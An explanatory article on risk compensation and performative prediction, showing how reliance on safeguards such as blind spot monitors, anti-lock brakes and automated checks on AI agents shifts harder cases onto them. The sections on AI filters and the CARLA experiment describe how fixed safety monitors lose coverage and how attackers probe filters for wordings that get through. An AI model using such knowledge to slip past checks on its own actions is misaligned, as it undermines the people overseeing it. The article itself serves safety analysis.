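# How trust in an AI safeguard can bring it riskier cases

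## What does it mean for trust to shift risk onto a safeguard?

People who trust a safety device sometimes change what they do because of it, so the device may have to handle more danger than its makers tested it on. Road safety researchers have argued about this since the 1970s. The question now also applies to the filters, alerts and automated checks around AI systems.

A blind spot warning in a car shows how trust can shift risk onto a safeguard. A car's mirrors don't show an area beside and behind it, so a driver has to look over their shoulder before changing lanes. The warning system monitors that area with radar or cameras and switches on a light when another vehicle is there. For the first few weeks, the driver watches the light and still looks over their shoulder. They never see a vehicle that the light missed, so they eventually stop looking. The system works as well as it did on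 the first day, but if it misses a fast car coming up from behind, the driver is no longer checking for one.

In the survey behind the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), 30% of owners with a blind spot system said they at least sometimes trusted it enough to change lanes without looking. Only 21% knew that such systems can fail to detect vehicles passing at very high speed. These are self-reports, and the Foundation calls them only suggestive. Drivers also skip the look for other reasons. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* describes a study on real highways in which older drivers checked the blind spot 24% of the time, compared with 53% for younger drivers. The number of drivers who don't look is therefore weak evidence of the system's effect, which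 is the difference between how often they look with it and how often they would have looked without it.

### The terms

The warning system is a *safeguard*, a feature meant to prevent or limit harm. Other examples are prescribing alerts in hospitals, content filters, and automated checks on the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for measures that prevent an AI system from causing harm. One reason to prefer the wider sense is that much of the evidence about trust comes from cars and hospitals.

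A *hazard* is a case that would cause harm if neither the safeguard nor a person stopped it. A car in the blind spot is a hazard when the driver wants to move over, even if the driver sees the warning light and waits.

The *input mix* is how many cases of each kind and severity reach the safeguard. For a blind spot monitor, these cases might be empty lanes, cars at ordinary speed, motorcycles, and cars closing fast. The *miss rate* is the share of hazards that the safeguard fails to stop, either overall or for one kind of hazard. This rate can differ widely between kinds. In tests by AAA, blind spot monitors detected motorcycles 26% later than passenger cars, and alerts for fast-moving vehicles often came too late for the driver to act. A monitor's overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of traffic it encounters.

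The look over the shoulder is the *backup*, the person or other check that may still stop a hazard the safeguard missed. A backup can also be another machine. Developers of AI systems put several safeguards in a row so that one may catch what another misses, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that the safeguard will work, for instance by checking less. Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it without acting on it. In the Foundation's survey, at least two in three owners said they trusted each of the technologies in their cars, but only 30% let the blind spot system replace a look. An *induced shift* is a change in the input mix caused by people relying on the safeguard. The *offset* is the part of the safeguard's expected benefit that is lost because behaviour changes. If engineers expect a warning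 to prevent 100 collisions a year and it prevents 80 because drivers have grown bolder or less watchful, the offset is a fifth of the expected benefit. Martens and Jenssen (2012) say in *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* that such changes in driving can reduce the benefit but do not normally eliminate it.

### Four things that can change

Reliance can change the number of hazards. Martens and Jenssen give the example of someone who takes the car instead of the train. That person makes more lane changes in a year, including more with another vehicle alongside.

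Trust can also change how hard the hazards are to detect. A driver who used to keep to quiet roads starts merging into fast traffic, where AAA found that the monitors performed worst. This matters even if the total number of lane changes doesn't rise.

Trust in a safeguard can also increase the harm that each hazard would do. A driver who used to change lanes only in town, and now does it at motorway speed, risks a worse collision each time. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether AI safety work could backfire, gives the example of a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she slips, so the fall does more damage. The example depends on her falling eventually. A driver may never crash, and the extra severity has to be weighed against the collisions that the warning prevents.

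Finally, reliance can change how often a person catches what the safeguard misses. The driver who has stopped turning their head catches almost nothing. Reliance can also change who is driving. Martens and Jenssen mention novices who drive because the car assists them, and a novice is a poorer backup than an experienced driver.

All four carry over to a programmer who lets an AI agent work under an automated check. The programmer may give the agent more tasks, or tasks of a kind that the check's designers never tried. They may switch the agent from a copy of a database to the live one, or stop reading what it did. These changes should be distinguished because a record that shows one of them may not show the others. For example, a log of tasks would show that the agent is getting more work, but not whether anyone reads the results.

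The input mix includes the number, difficulty and severity of hazards, but usually not the backup, which works alongside the safeguard or after it. When a person's check comes before the safeguard, however, dropping that check also changes the input mix. For example, if an office worker used to remove customers' names from a file before giving it to an AI assistant but now leaves that to a privacy filter, the filter receives names that the worker would have removed.

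### Taking more risk and checking less

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one feels better protected. At a world conference on injury prevention in 2000, James Hedlund described the hypothesis that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. It is also called behavioural adaptation, a term that can also cover other unintended changes in behaviour, and the Peltzman effect, after the economist whose 1975 study of car safety rules made the idea famous.

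The effect should not be expected from every safeguard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, summarises Hedlund's review and lists four factors on which the effect depends: whether people can see the measure, what they think it does for them, whether they have a motive to behave differently, and how far they control the situation. All four favour the effect when a driver in a hurry has a blind spot light. A steel beam inside the door is less likely to produce it, because few owners know the beam is there.

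Economists use the related term moral hazard for people taking greater risks because something shields them from the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) treats moral hazard and risk compensation as the same effect, and applies it to software that automatically undoes an AI agent's failed steps. Because the repairs happen quietly, developers can let the agent guess and fail more often, while someone else pays for the computing and bears the wider risk. The paper bases this argument on incentives and does not measure how developers behave. The developers' situation also differs from that of a driver, who will be in the car if it crashes. Risk compensation requires only that people feel protected, so it can occur even when the person who took the risk bears all the consequences of a failure.

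*Automation bias* means relying on an automated aid's output, or its lack of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. A driver who changes lanes because the warning light is off makes an error of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, links automation bias to complacency, the neglect of an automated task when other tasks compete for attention. Both experts and beginners showed complacency, and simple practice did not remove it.

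The difference is in what the driver thinks they are doing. A driver who weaves through traffic because the car has a warning light is taking more risk, even if they look over their shoulder every time. One who makes the same lane changes as before but has stopped looking may not feel that they are taking more risk, and may just have a wrong idea of what the light can do. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016), in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that such ideas form easily when a system seldom reaches its limits, because the driver has few chances to notice those limits.

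Checking less and taking more risks affect a safeguard in much the same way, because each leaves it more hazards to catch alone. Suppose that ten times a month a driver wants to change lanes when there is a car in the blind spot, and that looking always reveals the car. If the driver looks nine times out of ten, one hazard a month depends on the warning light alone. If the driver looks only half the time, five do. Five also do if the driver still looks nine times out of ten but drives so much more boldly that there are fifty such moments a month. A driver who makes both changes leaves twenty-five to the light alone. The resulting harm also depends on the light's miss rate and on what each collision would do, which a short formula can combine, but the load on the light grows regardless of either.

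### Changes with other causes

The mix of cases a safeguard receives can also change for reasons other than trust. The simplest is a change in the outside world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of predictive models that affect what they predict, contrasts two hospital examples. An ageing population changes which patients arrive, whatever software the hospital uses. A tool that sorts patients by urgency may itself change who arrives and when. Researchers call the outside change exogenous and the change the system causes endogenous.

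Most real cases are a blend, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the blend down:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the system in use and $\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)$ for the mix of cases at time $t$. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the mix that results from the response to the system, $P_t$ is the mix that the outside world supplies, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on $P_t$. When $\alpha_t$ is 0, the whole mix depends on the system, and when it is 1, the system has no influence on the mix. A hospital that sees sicker patients in the year after it installs an alert observes only $\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)$. To estimate $\alpha_t$, it needs a comparison, such as a similar hospital without the alert. Even $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is broader than an induced shift, since people respond to a system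 for reasons other than trust.

Attack is the clearest of those reasons. Someone who probes a content filter for wordings that get through is responding to the filter. But a person who relies on a safeguard wants it to work and often doesn't know where it is weak, while an attacker looks for weaknesses and deliberately sends cases there. A few attackers can do damage that many careless users would not, and when one weakness is fixed, they look for another. Some people fall in between. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms because patients the model rates as high-risk get extra care. This patient is gaming the system, but doesn't want to hurt anyone and has no particular trust in the model.

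Loss of skill is harder to tell from reliance, because it grows out of reliance. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, describes the loss as gradual, cumulative and easy to miss until it is too late to reverse. A driver who has only stopped looking can start again tomorrow, but a clinician who has lost the ability to spot tumours will be a weaker backup even when checking with full attention. Switching the safeguard off is a rough way to separate the two. If people soon perform as well as before, they had been relying on it, and if they do not, some skill has probably gone. The loss need not take years. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's finding that clinicians detected fewer tumours during colonoscopy after several months of working with AI assistance.

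### When the shift runs the other way

People can also send a safeguard easier cases than its makers tested it on. A driver may switch on lane keeping only on a clear, dry motorway and take over in roadworks. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how people use a general-purpose AI agent, gave the agent wide latitude in advisory and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others. If they act on that preference, a person will still check the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A safeguard used this way may build up an excellent record, but that record is a poor guide to how it would perform if people began to trust it with harder cases.

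A safeguard can also deter bad conduct or teach better habits. Yang, Agarwal and Konana, in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, propose that less urgent warnings in cars lead drivers to reflect and so to drive better in general. According to *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, audible speed warnings reduce speeding, so the car's other safety systems face fewer hazards. The same study found the audible warning switched on in only 14% of the vehicles that had it.

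## How can a safeguard do worse when nothing in it has changed?

Because a safeguard's overall miss rate depends on the mix of hazards that reach it, the rate can rise even though the safeguard handles each kind exactly as it did before. The harm that follows also depends on how many hazards arrive, whether anyone catches the misses, and how much damage each one does. A short formula combines these:

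$$\text{harm} = \sum_k N_k \times m_k \times (1-b_k) \times s_k$$

The sum runs over the kinds of hazard, $k$.

$N_k$ is the number of hazards of one kind in a given period, such as a year, and $m_k$ is the miss rate for that kind. Safety engineers distinguish the probability that a component fails when it has to act from its rate of failures over time (*Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis*, 2010). If a light misses one fast car in ten, a driver who meets fifty such cars a year can expect five misses and a driver who meets ten can expect one, although the miss rate is the same for both.

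The backup's catch rate on hazards that the safeguard has already missed, $b_k$, can be much lower than its catch rate on all hazards. Rain that hides a motorcycle from a camera also hides it from the driver, and a driver may look less carefully when the light is off. Researchers who measure how well drivers do with the light disconnected may therefore overestimate $b_k$. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also uses a conditional probability for the person. It multiplies the probability that the machine classifies an object correctly by the probability that the person acts given that classification.

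The severity $s_k$ is the average damage from a hazard that gets past both the safeguard and the backup. The formula leaves out harm that the safeguard itself causes, for instance when a false alarm makes a car brake and the car behind hits it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a safeguard misses 1% of easy hazards and 30% of hard ones. Each harm has a severity of 1, so the formula counts harms. In the first year, before anyone relies on the safeguard, it receives 900 easy hazards and 100 hard ones. It misses 9 easy and 30 hard, or 39 in all. People catch half of those, which leaves 19.5 harms.

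A few years later people trust it. They do more, take on harder things and check less. The safeguard now receives 1,200 easy hazards and 400 hard ones in a year. It still misses 1% of the easy hazards and 30% of the hard ones, so it misses 12 easy ones and 120 hard ones, or 132 in all. People catch only a tenth of these, which leaves 118.8 harms, about six times as many as before.

The rise splits into three steps:

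| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Misses | Share people catch | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reliance | 900 | 100 | 39 | 50% | 19.5 |
| More hazards, same mix | 1,440 | 160 | 62.4 | 50% | 31.2 |
| Same number, harder mix | 1,200 | 400 | 132 | 50% | 66 |
| People check less | 1,200 | 400 | 132 | 10% | 118.8 |

The extra volume multiplies harm by 1.6, the harder mix by about 2.1 and the loss of checking by 1.8. These multipliers are safer to quote than the number of harms each step adds, because that number depends on the order of the steps. In the table, the loss of checking adds 52.8 harms. If people had stopped checking before anything else changed, it would have added only 15.6, because there would have been fewer misses for them to overlook.

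Over the same period, the safeguard's overall catch rate falls from 96.1% to 91.75%. A manager who saw only those two figures might not be concerned. The fall reflects only the harder mix, since a catch rate doesn't depend on how many hazards arrive or what people do about the misses. Anyone who knew the new mix in advance could have calculated the 91.75% by reweighting the original test results. In practice, cases of the same kind are seldom so uniform. If reliance brings in the hardest of the "hard" cases, the 30% miss rate for that group will rise too. The safeguard would then seem to have deteriorated, but only because the "hard" label was too broad.

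The safeguard is still well worth having. Without it, people would face the original 1,000 hazards, catch half of them and suffer 500 harms. Judging by the first year, its makers would expect it to prevent 480.5 of those harms. It actually prevents 381.2, so changed behaviour offsets 99.3 harms, or about 21% of the expected benefit. The average harm would have to become more than four times as severe for changed behaviour to cancel the whole benefit. The comparison also leaves out what people gained by doing more.

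A sudden failure is more dangerous than never having had the safeguard. If the safeguard stopped working after people had come to rely on it, and they didn't change their behavior, 1,600 hazards a year would reach people who catch a tenth of them. The rest would cause harm at a rate of 1,440 a year until people noticed the failure and became careful again.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study a more general version of this problem, called performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a customer will default may charge them more interest, which makes a default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a clear road may send so many drivers there that the road fills up.

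Standard theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning a set of possible cases and how often each occurs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings $\theta$. They judge a model by its *performative risk*:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

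Here $z$ is a single case, $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on that case, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the cases the model brings about. $\theta$ appears twice because changing the model affects both how well it handles each case and which cases arrive.

If the loss is the harm that gets through, performative risk resembles the harm formula, except that it averages harm over cases instead of adding it up. Suppose trust in the invented safeguard brought it 9,000 easy hazards but only the original 100 hard ones, and people still caught half the misses. Harm per hazard would fall by about two thirds, but total harm would rise from 19.5 to 60. A team that wants to reduce total harm therefore has to track the number of hazards separately.

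The basic theory also leaves out time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review that shares its main title with the original paper, call the distribution map "stateless", meaning that the same model always brings about the same distribution, whenever anyone deploys it. But trust takes time to build. The driver with the blind spot light took weeks to stop looking, although the light stayed the same. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ therefore best describes how people behave once they are used to a safeguard, and a test in the first week may give quite different results.

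### Why stable performance need not mean the least harm

When the cases change, developers usually collect recent data, retrain the model and deploy it again. They may repeat this until retraining gives them back the model they already have. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

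This means that no other model would do better on the cases that this one brings about. A *performatively optimal* model minimises $\text{PR}(\theta)$, so each candidate is judged on the cases that it would itself bring about.

Call the invented safeguard version A, and suppose its developers could also build version B, which misses 4% of easy hazards and 25% of hard ones. People often see B miss something routine, so they stay as careful as they were in the first year. With B in use, there are 900 easy hazards and 100 hard ones, and people catch half of those B misses.

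Developers who run version A have data on 1,200 easy hazards and 400 hard ones. A misses 132 of these and B would miss 148, so retraining gives them A again. But if they deployed B, it would miss 61 hazards in a year, resulting in 30.5 harms instead of the 118.8 with A. Starting with B wouldn't help, because A would miss only 39 of the hazards that arise under B. The next retraining would replace B with A, and harm would rise almost fourfold as people relaxed.

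Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* means doing better on the cases that arise now, and *steering* means changing which cases arise. If people kept behaving as they do under version A, switching to B would add 14.4 harms. Once they became careful again, harm would fall by 102.7. Retraining accounts only for the 14.4 added harms. Steering isn't always benign, and the review points out that a platform can use it to shift people's consumption to suit itself.

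*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that retraining can even settle on the worst model available. In a simple case of the paper's example, the model is a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Deploying it makes every case equal to $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \theta z$. Retraining treats $z$ as fixed, and for a fixed $z$ the best choice is $\theta = z$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. Starting from 1, $\theta$ goes to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards 0. But putting $z = 0.75\,\theta$ into the loss gives $-\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2$, which is highest when $\theta$ is 0, so each round increases the loss and brings the model closer to the worst one.

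That loss is artificial, but it satisfies the smoothness and curvature conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges, so those conditions don't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together if the cases shift little when the model changes. Miller and colleagues reply that the bound on this distance is often too loose to be informative.

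Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because developers need only the data from the model they are running. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that checking optimality requires comparing all the possible models, each on the cases it would bring about. Data from one deployment isn't enough for that comparison. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating how the cases respond to different models, and then choosing a model with that response in mind. For a safeguard, this would mean finding out how people behave with version B before ruling it out.

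### Results from 2026

People often respond to a model in jumps, as when a driver stops looking over their shoulder altogether, but much of the earlier theory assumed that they respond weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give an example from Wisconsin schools. Pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff get extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

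If a small change in a prediction can make people's behaviour jump, there may be no stable model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged. One of the paper's examples works like a warning about an icy bridge. Drivers slow down only if the predicted chance of a crash is above one half, and someone crashes every day they don't slow down but never when they do. After a day without a crash, the retrained model predicts a chance of 0. Drivers then don't slow down, someone crashes, and the next model predicts 1. If each model is trained only on the latest day's data, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

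Farina and Perdomo's solution is to keep a set of successive models and pick one at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture can be made stable however people respond, if the models come from a *no-regret* procedure, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex. The proof also extends to settings where the data depend on every model deployed so far, which is closer to how trust builds up. By contrast, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when people respond strongly, according to a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

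A stable mixture still isn't necessarily the safest choice, and safety also depends on which loss function developers choose. On the icy bridge, a prediction of one half has the smallest squared error, but drivers don't slow down for it, so someone crashes every time. If the prediction is always 1, drivers slow down and nobody crashes, even though the prediction is always wrong.

The random mixture is hard to use in practice because developers have to deploy many models to find it. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give a method that needs roughly $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of settings in the model and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance from stability. They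 also prove that, when $\varepsilon$ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their method greatly reduces the number of deployments for a model with few settings, but it is of little use for a neural network with millions. Each extra deployment of a safeguard also exposes people to another version with unknown effects on them.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more reassuring result. It assumes that the average outcome for a case with features $x$ is

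$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

where $f^*$ is a *stable signal* that the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and $f_t$ is the current model's prediction. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly predictions feed back into outcomes. With a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 2 and there is no penalty, retraining takes a model that starts at 0 to 1, 3 and then 7 times the signal, and its predictions keep growing. With a penalty of 4, the model goes to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 times the signal and settles at a third. Its predictions are then too small but in the right proportions. A large enough penalty keeps retraining from running out of control, however strong the positive feedback is.

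The same algebra can be used to measure the feedback. Each change in the model is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to calculate $\beta$. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant across those models. If the outside world or people's trust is also changing, the ratio reflects those changes as well as the feedback.

In Hardt's model, deployment can change the frequency of each kind of case in almost any way, and retraining still gives the same prediction for each kind. A risk filter could therefore keep scoring dangerous tasks accurately while people sent it more and more of them, and retraining would not reduce their number.

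### A better driver and a less useful monitor

A harder mix can come from machines as well as people. When a machine changes, the safeguard watching it can face different hazards. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars. Their controller was a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. A separate safety monitor used a laser scanner to track obstacles and braked if the car came too close. The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

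The researchers saved the controller at five stages of a single training run, C1 to C5, at intervals that the paper doesn't specify. They planned a trip from each of 150 places in the simulated city and ran each trip in four levels of traffic, with four random variations at each level, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per controller.

Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until the car arrived or crashed. The researchers then replayed the drive with the monitor on but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor could have braked at any time, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would not have shown whether the monitor could handle that hazard. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes it prevented, or one minus its miss rate.

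Training made the controller much safer by itself. In ordinary traffic it went from 0.95 crashes per kilometre at C1 to 0.29 at C5, although C3 and C4 were worse than C2. The monitor's coverage fell over the same period from 76% to 57%. The comparison between C2 and C5, the two best controllers, is the most striking:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Monitor's coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
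|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 was the better driver at every level of traffic, but with the monitor on, the car crashed more often with C5 than with C2. With twice as many vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it. C5 had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor used to catch, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor couldn't stop. In the formula, the number of hazards fell by about 30%, but the miss rate rose from about a quarter to about two fifths, which more than offset the drop in hazards.

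This means engineers can't reliably measure the monitor's coverage once and then predict each new controller's crash rate by multiplying the monitor's miss rate by that controller's hazard rate. Using the coverage measured with C2, this method predicts an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5 across the four levels of traffic, but the simulation gave 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller.

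The researchers offer the experiment only as proof that this can happen, and how often it happens in real cars is unknown. Even their best controller crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. In ordinary traffic, the difference between C2 and C5 with the monitor on was only about 4%, and a second training run might have gone differently. The car with its monitor was also safer at C5 than at C1 in all four levels of traffic, so training helped overall. The tables don't separate crashes by type, so the harder mix of cases is an inference, but a strong one because the monitor never changed. The experiment also left out crashes caused by false alarms and had no human backup.

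An earlier version of the experiment gave a weaker effect. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021), in slides also titled *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, reported that the monitor prevented 75% of crashes with C1, 82% with C2 and 74% with C5. But the share of its alarms that were justified fell sharply, from 63% with C1 to 10% with C5. Some fall is expected when a controller improves, because there are fewer real hazards to trigger justified alarms.

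No user caused the shift in this simulation, so it was not an induced shift. But the simulation isolates one step of the worked example, the harder mix, and shows that this step alone can outweigh a fall in the number of hazards. The same thing could happen when a company upgrades an AI agent but keeps the automated check it built for the old one. If people also trusted the new agent more and read less of its work, the backup would weaken too.

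No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but later work addresses the practical problem. Vardal and colleagues (2024) describe a process for autonomous systems in which engineers recreate the monitors whenever they retrain the model. In the talk *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems*, Bondavalli (2024) proposed classifiers that reject cases they are unsure of and pass them to other components. In tests on three tabular datasets, a design that checked each input before accepting a prediction rejected at least 82% of cases of an unknown kind, while one that checked only the classifier's output rejected at most 4%. Rejecting a case doesn't make it safe, because the outcome still depends on whether the backup component can handle it.

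## Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

The simulated car had no driver, but a real driver may feel safer with a new safety device and go faster or follow more closely. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to a set of safety rules by taking so much more risk that the rules saved no lives. Later studies of the same rules found that drivers had responded much less or not at all. Anti-lock brakes are a better test because researchers have both counted crashes and watched how people drive with them.

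### Peltzman's estimate

US rules introduced in the 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman (1975), in *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, concluded that the rules had brought almost none of this benefit. This was partly because car buyers would have wanted some of the added safety anyway, and partly because of risk compensation, meaning that drivers took more risks once they had the protection.

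Peltzman reasoned that people accept a higher chance of dying in order to drive faster or more aggressively. A seat belt makes such driving less deadly for them, so they do more of it. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the research, points out that the theory doesn't predict how much more. The extra risk might cancel out a tenth of the added safety or all of it. But because a belt protects the people in the car and not pedestrians, the theory suggests that if belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians should die even while fewer occupants do. Peltzman reported this pattern in US data for 1947 to 1972, along with a rise in non-fatal accidents.

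To find the benefit of the rules, he had to estimate how many people would have died without them. He projected the death rate forward from the years before the rules, using income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a trend over time. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), he recalled that his research assistant compared this projection with the actual death rate and couldn't find any benefit. But the result depends heavily on the projection. If the devices saved as many lives as the engineers thought, a projection a sixth too low would have hidden the whole benefit.

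Critics attacked that projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* describes his equations as too unstable for prediction and says that some variables were arbitrary, some overlapped and important ones were missing. His analysis of changes over time also conflicted with his comparison across places. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants.

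Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Vrolix reports that when Garbacz later studied US seat belt laws, he found no significant fall in occupant deaths and a rise in deaths among other road users. Studies of national death statistics can evidently reach quite different answers, depending on the measure and the model.

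### Wilde's fixed target

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, called *risk homeostasis*, in which people hold risk at a fixed level, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. Drivers keep comparing the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept. If they feel safer than they need to, they speed up or pay less attention until the two match. The resulting accidents affect how dangerous driving seems, so the adjustment continues. On this theory, drivers offset practically all of a safety device's benefit in the long run unless their target also changes, which a reward for crash-free driving might achieve.

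Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, where drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. In Wilde's account, the change made driving feel more dangerous, so people drove very carefully until they learned otherwise. This is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived danger, but weak evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because once people were used to the new side, the roads may have been about as dangerous as before.

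The main objection to Wilde's theory is that it can explain any result. *Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) summarises the researcher Rune Elvik's argument that whether accidents fall or stay the same, the theory can explain it by assuming that people's target level of risk did too. Researchers could rule this out only by measuring the target separately, and Wilde didn't say how to do that. He also stated the theory for whole populations, which makes it hard to test on individual drivers.

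Britain's seat belt law provided a more practical test of Wilde's theory. The geographer John Adams, a leading supporter of the theory, warned Parliament that belted drivers would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, and that these extra casualties would cancel out the reduction among car occupants. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports that studies two years after the law did not support this prediction. Vrolix describes a separate analysis by Harvey and Durbin, which found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers but increases in deaths of about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin couldn't exclude other causes for those increases. Even if the law caused them, the increases fit partial compensation better than a fixed target level of risk.

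Most researchers have settled on that weaker position. According to Pfafferott, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, accepted in 1990 that drivers adapt to safety measures, but chose the neutral word "adaptation" to avoid Wilde's theory. The group considered adaptation proven for anti-lock brakes and studded tyres, but not for seat belts. Research on other kinds of protection also separates compensation from homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, treats compensation as a change in behaviour that can be partial, and homeostasis as one possible psychological explanation for it.

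### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can keep steering. They work well on test tracks, especially on slippery surfaces, and a German study predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. But drivers whose cars stop and steer better can also drive faster or follow more closely for the same apparent risk.

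In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because people who choose better brakes may already be more careful, or may drive more. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The anti-lock brakes did not reduce the number of accidents. Pfafferott says that drivers with them had rather more accidents, but Vrolix notes that the difference was small and not statistically significant. Drivers with anti-lock brakes did drive faster, take sharper turns, keep less accurately to their lane and leave themselves a shorter view ahead. They also braked very hard more often and caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Another year of records from the same company again showed no overall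 difference in accidents, although the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The researchers proposed six ways drivers might offset the benefit. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. An inattentive driver may miss a hazard, while an overconfident one may see it but rely on the brakes to avoid it.

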